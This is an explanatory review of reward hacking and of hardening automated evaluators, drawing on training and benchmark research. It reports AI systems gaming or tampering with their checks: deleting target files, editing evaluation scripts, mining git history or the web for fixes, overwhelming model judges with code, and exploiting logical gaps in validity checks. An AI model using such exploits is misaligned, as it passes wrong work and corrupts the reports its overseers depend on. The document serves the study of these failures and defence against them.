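# Automated evaluators that resist exploitation, and why their loopholes are still mostly patched by hand

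## What is an automated evaluator, and what does it mean to exploit one?

An automated evaluator is a program, an AI model or a simulator that scores work without a person examining it. Test suites grade code, proof checkers grade mathematics, timing scripts measure how fast a program runs, and language models grade essays or web pages against a list of criteria. AI developers rely on them because training, selecting and ranking a modern system takes far more judgements than people could supply. An evaluator's scores rarely match exactly the judgement of the people who set the task, and a system optimised hard for those scores tends to find ways to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

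The problem is older than language models. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the in-game score as its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race.

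### One program and its tests

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts any list of numbers in ascending order. This is the *true objective*, which is what the people who set the task want done, whether or not anyone can measure it. She cannot try every possible list, so she writes unit tests, short programs that run the function on chosen inputs and check the results. The share of tests passed is the *proxy metric*, the score that stands in for the true objective. The *evaluator* is whatever computes that score, here the tests and the script that runs them. A *verifier* is an evaluator in the form of a program that checks a submission, usually returning pass or fail.

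*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, describes a similar case from when MIT Lincoln Labs tried out GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving patches. GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. Its patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

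The patch is an *exploit*, one concrete way of scoring well without doing the task, and the submission is an *accepted error*, a wrong answer that the evaluator passes. Closing the gap takes more than one attempt. If the tests also require the output to be as long as the input, a program that returns a row of zeros passes. If they require the input's numbers in the right order, they define sorting correctly, but only for the inputs in the suite, so a program that stores those answers still passes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) makes the same point about AI training, where a verifier that runs only visible tests can reward code that does not implement the intended function.

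Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put this in symbols. For a task $x$ and an output $y$, let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true reward and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ the proxy. The gap between them is $r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$. A gap does no harm by itself, since an evaluator that gives every submission ten points too many still ranks them correctly. The proxy is misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true reward ranks outputs. Evaluators get into this position because they compress: many different behaviours map to the same score, and the working sort and the empty list both land on "pass". (Stricter formal definitions count it as hacking only when optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward.)

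### Where systems optimise against evaluators

In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier checks each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes how the team builds such tasks for code. They take a change that developers merged into a real software project, separate the fix from the tests that came with it, and restore the project to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. The test results then serve as the reward. This procedure shows that the tests can distinguish the original bug from the original fix, but not whether they give correct results for the thousands of other patches a model might write.

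Model judges also serve as rewards, and they have their own weaknesses. During training runs for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to embed strings of increasingly complex code in its outputs. The strings overwhelmed the language model judging the outputs and led it to accept wrong work. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a style check.

*Search over programs* leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the pressure through selection. The simplest version, best-of-N, generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Evolutionary search repeats this step. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, a language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the high scorers are used in the next round. The user typically writes the evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration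 and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One source was a verifier that checked a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, only at separate points. A function can pass that check and still be negative between the points. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another mathematical project with AlphaEvolve, reports apparently perfect scores that came from a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring.

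*Public benchmarks* are fixed sets of tasks with an evaluator attached. Developers do much of the optimisation themselves by comparing versions of a system and keeping the ones that score higher. They then publish the result, so an exploit distorts a ranking as well as a product. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, points out that a gain can come from better search or from an evaluator that drifts from true quality, and that a leaderboard does not show which. How often this matters varies. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model review 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and the model judged only 12 to be wrong.

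### Tampering, leaked answers and logical hacks

*Tampering* changes the evaluator, its inputs or its reported result. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores. One of them had deleted the target files, and with the files missing, the test function gave every program full marks.

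*Reading leaked answers* means finding the solution somewhere it should not have been, without tampering with the evaluator. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately creates a harmless version by planting a hidden solution file in the environment and counting any reading of it as a hack. Accidental versions are common. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, agents have found material in a project's stored history that they should not have had. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists this among several documented exploits.

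The Qwen Team counted both kinds of behaviour in an automated review of its model Qwen-Turbo's attempts at coding tasks. The model tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.25% of attempts, searched the project's history in 21.11%, and retrieved solution material, such as the original fix, in 4.32%. Attempts that retrieved solution material passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts and 41% for those with tampered scripts. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories, which may be why searching them no longer helped. These are correlations, and a model may take shortcuts mainly on tasks it finds hard, but they suggest that leaked answers were the more effective route once the obvious loopholes were closed.

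A *logical hack* uses a gap in what the evaluator checks, while the evaluator runs exactly as written. The empty list is one example. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report another in *Evolution or Illusion?*, where they ran three evolutionary search methods on a scheduling problem. Each workload held 100 transactions, and a program scored higher the sooner its schedule finished. The validity check confirmed that a schedule properly ordered the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100. The best program from one method, AdaEvolve, scheduled only one transaction per workload and scored 21,277, about four times the best earlier result.

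Logical hacks are the hardest of these exploits to notice, because nothing in the run is broken. Tampering leaves a deleted file or an altered test behind, and a monitor can log every time an agent opens a file it should not. In the scheduling case, the program and the validity check both ran, the score was computed correctly, and the log looked like that of a successful run. The only fault was that the program violated an intention nobody had written into the code. A fourfold jump in score at least looks suspicious, but a smaller gain may not. The best program from a different method, OpenEvolve, scored 4,973 against 4,386 for the best complete schedule, a 13% gain that could pass for ordinary progress. It had dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one of its three workloads.

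These categories are not sharply separated, and finer ones exist, such as the eight classes of flaw in the benchmark audit BenchJack. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the game StarCraft II that learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them, where the game's built-in AI took over and won the battles. The researchers changed the boundary, so the case counts as a bug in the environment. If they had penalised the agents for the handover instead, the same behaviour would count as a flaw in the reward.

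### Why rare exploits win

An exploit can be very rare and still get the highest score. Suppose each candidate independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit that outscores every honest candidate. The top scorer among N candidates is then an exploit unless all N are honest, so the probability that it is an exploit is $1 - 0.999^N$. That is about 1% among 10 candidates, 63% among 1,000 and over 99.9% among 10,000. The candidates come from the same source in all three cases, and the only change is in the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard the search or training pushes on the score.

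A larger search can offset a partial fix. If a fix removes nine exploits in ten, so that one candidate in 10,000 still exploits the evaluator, a search over 10,000 candidates again has a 63% chance of producing at least one exploit. Real searches work at that scale; for example, AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples from its language model, and its predecessor FunSearch used millions. Candidates in real searches also aren't independent, which usually makes exploits more likely. An evolutionary search generates new candidates from high-scoring ones, so it builds on any exploit that succeeds. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more frequent, so an exploit that starts in one candidate in 1,000 becomes more common.

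In the scheduling experiment, AdaEvolve produced its one-transaction program in two of forty independent runs. A single run would therefore have had a 5% chance of producing it, and three runs about a 15% chance. Many published comparisons of such methods use one to three runs. More generally, the more candidates a search ranks, the more likely it is that the evaluator overrates the top one. Akhbari calls this effect an "overfitting tax".

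A verifier that only passes or fails calls for a different calculation, because no exploit can outscore a correct answer. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits the chance of ending up with a correct answer into two factors: the probability that the verifier accepts anything at all, and the share of accepted candidates that are correct. More samples raise only the first. The rest of the accepted candidates make up the *hacked share*:

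$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p\tau + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, is about 5% on a task the model gets right half the time and 83% on a task it gets right once in a hundred attempts. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the harder task produces many more wrong answers for it to accept. Extra sampling adds accepted answers mainly on these hard tasks, because many attempts fail before one is accepted.

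Measurements on mathematical problems fit this. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck solutions that a verifier had accepted. The experts found that 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong on problems where it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. One of the model judges given the same job marked only 12.6% of that last group as wrong, so a second automated evaluator would have missed most of the errors.

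Even random errors make a verifier much less useful. An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used 512 school-level mathematics questions with 32 sampled answers each. When a perfect verifier chose among them, 77% of the final answers were correct. With 10% of the verdicts flipped at random, the result was 53%. With 30% flipped, it was 29%, well below the 46% from taking the most common answer without a verifier. A verifier that looked only at the answer's format, which correlates weakly with correctness, reached 21%, no better than choosing at random.

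The same divergence grows during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards from a weaker model judge with those from a stronger reference panel. The weaker judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Using a better judge reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, as when a basketball team drafts on height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency*, 2019). In the extremal kind, selection reaches extremes where the old relationship between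 proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, acting on the metric breaks its link to the goal. In the adversarial kind, an agent with goals of its own undermines the metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the adversarial kind aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. The *Gaia2* agent, which overwhelmed its judge with code, suggests that this reason no longer holds.

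### Accepting wrong work and rejecting valid work

An evaluator can err by accepting wrong work (a false positive) or rejecting valid work (a false negative). Reward hacking is a form of false positive, but both errors harm training, because false positives reinforce wrong behaviour and false negatives penalise right behaviour.

*Hardening* an evaluator means changing it or its surroundings so that exploits fail and legitimate solutions still pass. A stricter check can block more exploits, but it always risks rejecting some valid work. Sometimes that risk is close to zero. For example, if a scheduler must handle 100 transactions, checking that it handled all 100 rules out no valid solution. Often the risk is larger. Suppose the sorting programmer now wants to sort customer records by age, and she blocks every exploit she knows of by requiring the exact output of her own program. She will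 also fail a correct program that puts two customers of the same age in the other order. A repair that blocks valid solutions along with exploits is an *over-restriction*.

So a hardened evaluator needs two measurements. The *attack success rate* is the fraction of deliberate attempts to exploit it that succeed, and the *legitimate solve rate* is the fraction of honest attempts that it accepts. Either rate can look excellent alone. For example, an evaluator that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero. Both rates depend on *correctness labels*, which are judgements of whether a submission really does the task and must come from a source independent of the evaluator. Rao and colleagues' human experts supplied such labels.

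The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened, accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. Rajan set a language model to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the issue, then ran each passing patch against the reference fix. On 22.4% of 49 tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference, and a stronger attacking model raised that to 57.8%. Not every difference is a mistake, but in 21.8% of tasks the stronger model's patch differed from the reference on an input that the issue itself describes. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the benchmark, which found that at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions. Adding tests can easily make that worse. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the reference fix.

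## Can a proxy metric be made impossible to exploit?

Each fix to the sorting tests closed one gap and left another. A metric would end that sequence if no change in a system's behaviour could raise the score while making the work worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined this property in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and proved that almost no metric has it.

They work with *policies*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average. Let $J_1$ be the value under the true reward and $J_2$ the value under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

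$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Ties do not count, so an unhackable proxy can still give equal scores to good and mediocre work.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. The proxy is hackable because it ranks these choices in the opposite order from the true reward. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward, so this simplified metric is safe.

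The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day (0.6 to 0.5), but lower on the true reward (0.6 to 1.5).

### The impossibility theorem

Skalse and colleagues proved that this failure is general. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an *open set* (roughly, a policy and every sufficiently small change to it). Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

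*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again with a simple geometric argument. At any policy, one direction of small change raises the true value fastest, and one raises the proxy fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If they are the same at every policy, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies the same way.

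The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. In a summary of the 2022 paper, also titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse notes that it covers the sets of policies that are nearly optimal, nearly deterministic or close to a trusted starting policy, because each contains an open set.

The theorem implies that a real evaluator cannot use a simplified metric that both omits some of what people care about and stays safe no matter how much it is optimised. It does not show that training will ever reach the bad pair of policies, or that the difference between them is large enough to matter. Skalse and colleagues therefore call their definition conservative, and they leave open when a hackable proxy is safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

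The theorem also does not strictly apply to a language model, whose weights can represent only a small fraction of all possible policies. But the geometric argument still applies. Wherever the weight change that most improves the score points in a different direction from the one that most improves the work, some small change to the weights improves the score and makes the work worse.

### Finite sets of policies

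The result is more hopeful when there are only finitely many policies to compare. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and does not score them all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the original statement lacked a condition, which is that the policies' *visit counts* (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line.

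The proof shows why the condition matters. Suppose we gradually change the true reward into its opposite. Every ranking is reversed by the end, so at some point two policies must tie for the first time. At that point no pair has swapped places, so the reward is unhackable, and the tie makes it different from the true reward. Now suppose the only policies are to clean one room never, half the time or always. Their visit counts lie on a line, so any reward must favour more cleaning, favour less cleaning or be indifferent. All the policies therefore tie at the same point, and the only unhackable proxies are those that copy the true ranking and the useless one that ranks all three policies equally.

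The correction is minor, since few real sets of policies lie on a line. More seriously, the construction starts from the true reward, which the evaluator's designer doesn't have. A best-of-N search compares a finite set of candidates, so a safe simplified score for them exists, but finding it this way requires knowing which candidates are really better. In a summary, Skalse similarly concludes that the theorem is unlikely to help much in practice, because the safe proxy can be the true reward with a tiny change.

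### The argument from finite evaluation

These theorems are about whether a bad pair of policies exists, not about which way an optimised system tends to move. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it moves predictably towards neglecting whatever the evaluator misses. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people paid on measured results shift effort away from work that is hard to measure. The argument rests on five axioms:

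- The quality of the work has $N$ dimensions, with $N$ at least 2.
- The evaluator captures only $K$ of them, with $K < N$.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluator.
- The agent has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
- When an agent has several tools, combinations of tools create further dimensions of quality.

A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluator's score, rather than the true objective, drives the agent. A quality with true weight $w$ has an effective weight of $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$ if the evaluator captures it with weight $r$, and $(1-\lambda)w$ if the evaluator misses it. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a quality the evaluator misses, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal.

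Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to divide between tested and untested inputs. Both matter equally, and the quality of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so the best split is five hours each. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and an evaluator weight equal to the true weight, the effective weights are 1 for tested inputs and 0.5 for untested ones. The agent then spends eight hours on tested inputs and two on untested ones, and the total value falls by about 5%.

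The first four axioms lead to neglect, which can be mild and need not be as drastic as deleting the target files. The conclusion also depends heavily on the axiom that the evaluator misses something. Wang and Huang accept that this axiom fails when evaluation covers every dimension, which they consider possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI.

They also consider the objection that one judge could assess a whole piece of work at once. They reply that a judge that returns a single score controls only one dimension, however complex its internal workings. This reply is unconvincing because the true objective in their own model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent that optimised that number would do exactly what people want. The problem is whether the score responds correctly to every quality, which the number of scores does not determine.

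The fifth axiom supports a separate result about agents with tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation team that adds five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage tends to zero as tools are added unless the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools. This calculation weights all dimensions equally, though, and many pairs of tools may hardly matter.

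Wang and Huang end with two unproved conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent starts using resources to make its work harder to evaluate. The second is that as the agent becomes more capable, results may then get worse for the people using it, at least over some range.

### When accepted errors take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines what happens during training by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier accepts or rejects each answer, never changes, and never rejects a correct answer. Each answer is therefore correct, wrong but accepted, or rejected, and the model produces these three kinds with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. The verifier accepts an answer with probability $p = p_G + p_H$, and the hacked share of accepted answers is $q = p_H/p$.

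Training increases $p$. Moya and colleagues treat it as *gradient flow*, an idealisation in which the model's weights move smoothly in whatever direction raises $p$ fastest. The reward depends only on the total, so it does not distinguish correct answers from accepted errors. Since $p_G = p(1-q)$, the probability of a correct answer changes at the rate

$$\dot{p}_G = (1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q},$$

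where a dot means the rate of change during training. Rising acceptance adds correct answers and a rising hacked share removes them. When the second effect is larger, the score goes up and the work gets worse.

Whether the hacked share rises depends on how the model's weights tie the three kinds of answer together. For each kind, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which points in the direction that makes that kind more likely fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

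$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

Moya and colleagues call the term containing $q$ *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so they are reinforced more as they become more common. Hack bias is never negative. The remaining term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones. For example, a coding model that learns to avoid crashes might improve most on programs that just return stored answers, because such programs contain little code that could crash. Leakage can also be negative, and the hacked share falls if it is negative enough.

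The smallest case has one answer of each kind. The model stores a number $\theta$ for each answer and uses the *softmax* rule, under which an answer's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta}$. In the order correct, accepted error, rejected, $s_H - s_G$ is $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $s_G - s_N$ is $(1, 0, -1)$. The leakage is therefore $-1$, the hack bias is $2q$, and the condition becomes $2q - 1 > 0$, or

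$$q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Whichever accepted answer starts ahead wins. Training raises the number for each accepted answer in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the more common one pulls further ahead. Suppose the model starts with a 20% chance of the correct answer, 30% of the accepted error and 50% of the rejected answer. Solving the equations gives this path:

| Accepted | Correct | Accepted error | Hacked share |
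|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 85% | 28% | 57% | 67% |
| 99% | 17% | 82% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 7% | 93% | 93% |

The model improves at first, then becomes worse than it was at the start, while its score rises throughout. If the correct answer instead starts at 30% and the error at 20%, their results swap and the correct answer becomes the dominant one.

The threshold of one half is specific to this example. In simulations of simple one-step decisions, Moya and colleagues found that when the hacked share started at 10%, correctness rose throughout. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. Before reinforcement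 learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers deliberately made the exploit easy to learn, so these figures do not indicate how often this happens in practice. They do show that the effect also occurs in ordinary training, which takes finite steps and works from samples.

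### What the training record cannot reveal

A developer cannot detect this from a rising score, but also has the rest of the training record, including every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and gradient. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what anyone can do with that record alone.

A monitor that reads only the training record cannot detect whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Suppose two worlds have the same model, verifier and random draws, but every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training makes the same updates and produces identical records. The monitor must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

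A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong still can't tell from the record which ones. Suppose some accepted answers are right and others wrong in one world, and all those labels are swapped in another. The records are the same in both worlds, and any guess about a particular answer is right in one and wrong in the other. The monitor is therefore wrong about that answer at least half the time in at least one of them.

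A training method that sees only the record also cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The right adjustment makes the wrong accepted answers rarer without reducing the correct ones, but the same swap exchanges these two groups and leaves the record unchanged. The method therefore makes the same adjustment in both worlds, and that adjustment can be right in at most one of them.

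These limits apply to guarantees, so a particular monitor can still work well on a particular task. They assume a fixed verifier, so they do not cover training in which developers add tests partway through. The proofs also assume that the verifier never rejects correct answers, but they still hold without that assumption, because dropping it leaves more possibilities to tell apart.

The most important assumption is that the monitor has no outside knowledge of the task. The record contains the full text of every answer, so anyone who knows what sorting means can see that returning an empty list is not sorting. The proofs exclude such knowledge by treating every labelling of the accepted answers as possible, including one in which the empty list is correct.

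### What outside information can add

Working detectors avoid the limits by ruling out some of those labellings. Some of the methods that Moya and colleagues survey monitor a model's written reasoning. They work only if the model writes down what it is doing and the monitor can recognise which plans count as cheating. Another method measures how much reasoning a model needs before it can pass the verifier, and treats a very early pass as a sign of a shortcut. This should work when shortcuts take less reasoning than honest solutions, but less well when an honest solution is easy. A method called Grift groups answers by the weight changes they would cause, and a person then labels each group after inspecting examples from it.

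How well each method works depends on the knowledge it adds. A rule against editing test files catches a lot of tampering, but catching logical hacks requires knowledge of the task beyond what the verifier already checks. A second model judge may provide some of that knowledge, though Rao and colleagues' recheck showed that such a judge can miss a lot. Correctness labels provide it directly, and Moya and colleagues use them to correct training in their experiments.

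Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, show that hidden data can support a real guarantee, though a narrow one. They reward a model for each reduction in its prediction error on a fixed test set that it cannot see or choose, and charge it for each increase. If $E_t$ is the error after step $t$, the total reward is

$$(E_0 - E_1) + (E_1 - E_2) + \dots + (E_{T-1} - E_T) = E_0 - E_T.$$

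The intermediate errors cancel when the rewards are added up, so a model cannot increase its total reward by forgetting something and learning it again. With a finite test set, the measured error can differ from the error on the whole population. If that difference is at most $\Delta$ for every model that training could reach, the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, however long training runs.

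The guarantee fails if the reward ignores increases in error, or if the model is scored on data it chose itself. It is also too weak to be useful when a model can memorise the test set, because $\Delta$ is then large. In one experiment, a model trained directly on a 24-example test set appeared to improve by 2.39 but got 1.50 worse on fresh data. An attacker who saw only the scores also exceeded the $2\Delta$ limit in all 20 runs, until Mittal and Gupta restricted the feedback, for example by rounding the scores or drawing fresh samples.

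But this guarantee assumes that the true objective is prediction error on the whole population. It limits the damage from testing on a sample, and doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing.

### Limiting optimisation

Real systems do not optimise without limit, and optimising an imperfect proxy moderately can be useful. In the three-answer example, a developer who stopped training at 85% acceptance would have raised the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 28%, even though the wrong answer that the evaluator accepts was initially more likely than the correct one.

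Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study this trade-off for objectives that score only the outcome and ignore how the agent reached it. They first ask how much a proxy must encode about the true objective before a highly capable agent can optimise it safely. Under their assumptions the number of bits is at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(u)\big).$$

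Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable average reward, $u$ is roughly the average reward from optimising an arbitrary objective, and $a$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term measures how much a coin flip with probability $v$ differs from one with probability $u$. The proxy must carry many bits to identify a good outcome when such outcomes are rare, and it must identify many alternatives when any single outcome is hard to reach.

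Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent the requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes. The bound reaches terabytes only if optimising an arbitrary objective almost never ends well. With $v = 0.5$, $u = 0.01$ and $a$ at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes. The basic theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays large.

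Their result on constrained capability, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, is more encouraging. They start from the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the true objective. The agent then maximises

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - (\text{distance from the starting policies}),$$

where distance is again a KL divergence and $\lambda$ is now the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that budget and some positive $\lambda$ give a better true result than no optimisation at all. The main condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they really do.

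Near $\lambda = 0$, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies, so a little pressure helps if policies that score well on the proxy also tend to be better. Strong pressure favours policies that were rare at the start, and the covariance does not guarantee that those are better. The theorem does not show which proxy or $\lambda$ to use, or how large the gain will be.

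Developers often limit optimisation pressure by stopping training early or penalising distance from a starting model. Moya and colleagues show that if the KL divergence from the starting model is at most $D$, the probability of an accepted error can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. For example, a model that starts with accepted errors in 1% of its answers and stays within a divergence of 0.02 can produce them in at most 11%. This is compatible with Skalse's theorem, since bad pairs of policies still exist close to the starting model and the bound only limits the damage they can do. The bound limits improvement in the same way. The penalty can also do harm, because it pulls a model back towards its starting point even when the model has become more accurate.

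A comparable bound applies when the evaluator is a simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes the definition to count only disagreements larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step and the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most $\delta$, planning is safe in this sense whenever the effective number of steps is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. For example, an error of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 1 allow just under 100 steps, and planning ten times further at the same tolerance requires an error a hundred times smaller.

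All of these limits require knowing something that the score does not provide, such as how accurate the simulator is or how often the starting model already errs. Early stopping has the same problem. In the three-answer example, the score rises smoothly past the point where correctness peaks, so only correctness labels would show that the peak had passed. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as people watch what the agent does. They note that designers can usually patch a failure once they have seen it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

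## How are loopholes fixed by hand, and where does that fail?

Nobody can list every exploit in advance, so developers mostly wait for one to appear and then fix the evaluator by hand. This usually starts when someone notices a score that looks too good. They read the record of the run to work out how the system earned it, and change the evaluator or its environment. The developers then rerun the system and correct any results they have already published.

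Klissarov and colleagues found a loophole in recorded games of Motif, an agent they trained to play the dungeon game NetHack. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, which earlier methods often failed to do. Motif passed the success check in 40% of attempts. According to Dharna and colleagues, the recordings showed that the agent stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen change shape at random. Often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle, and the check accepted it. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this loophole, which was no evidence that the check was sound.

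### One leak, several repairs

A SWE-bench task gives the agent a copy of a real software project as it stood before developers fixed a particular bug. The copy includes the project's history, stored in the version-control system git. Unless someone removes them, this history also contains later versions, including the fix. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents were searching the history for information about later changes, according to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST.

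The benchmark's maintainers already had code for hiding later versions, but it missed some of them, so they released new task environments. SWE-bench had been public since 2023, and the gap was discovered only when newer models began to exploit it, so it may have affected two years of results. SWE-bench publishes logs of the runs behind its leaderboard, so outsiders could estimate how far the leak had affected earlier entries. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* cites this as a reason for other evaluators to publish their logs.

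The repair did not fix other benchmarks built the same way. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes the same leak in the newer SWE-bench Pro and in Multi-SWE, another set of coding tasks. In 2026 Superconductor, a company that runs its own comparisons of coding agents, caught agents searching GitHub for the original fix and wrote a cleanup script. The script keeps the git history up to the starting point and deletes everything that could lead to a later version, including temporary pointers and leftover data that git normally keeps for a while. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, removes the whole history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring.

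Cursor's method is simpler to get right, but it removes earlier history that engineers legitimately use, since old changes often explain why code looks the way it does. Superconductor kept that history for this reason. The fixes are also on the internet, so both companies restricted network access as well. In earlier tests by CAISI, OpenAI's model o3 had downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair.

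Closing both routes does not fix the weak tests that Rajan exploited and that Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already criticised in *UTBoost*. An agent with no access to history or network can still submit a wrong patch that passes these tests, and may do so unintentionally.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

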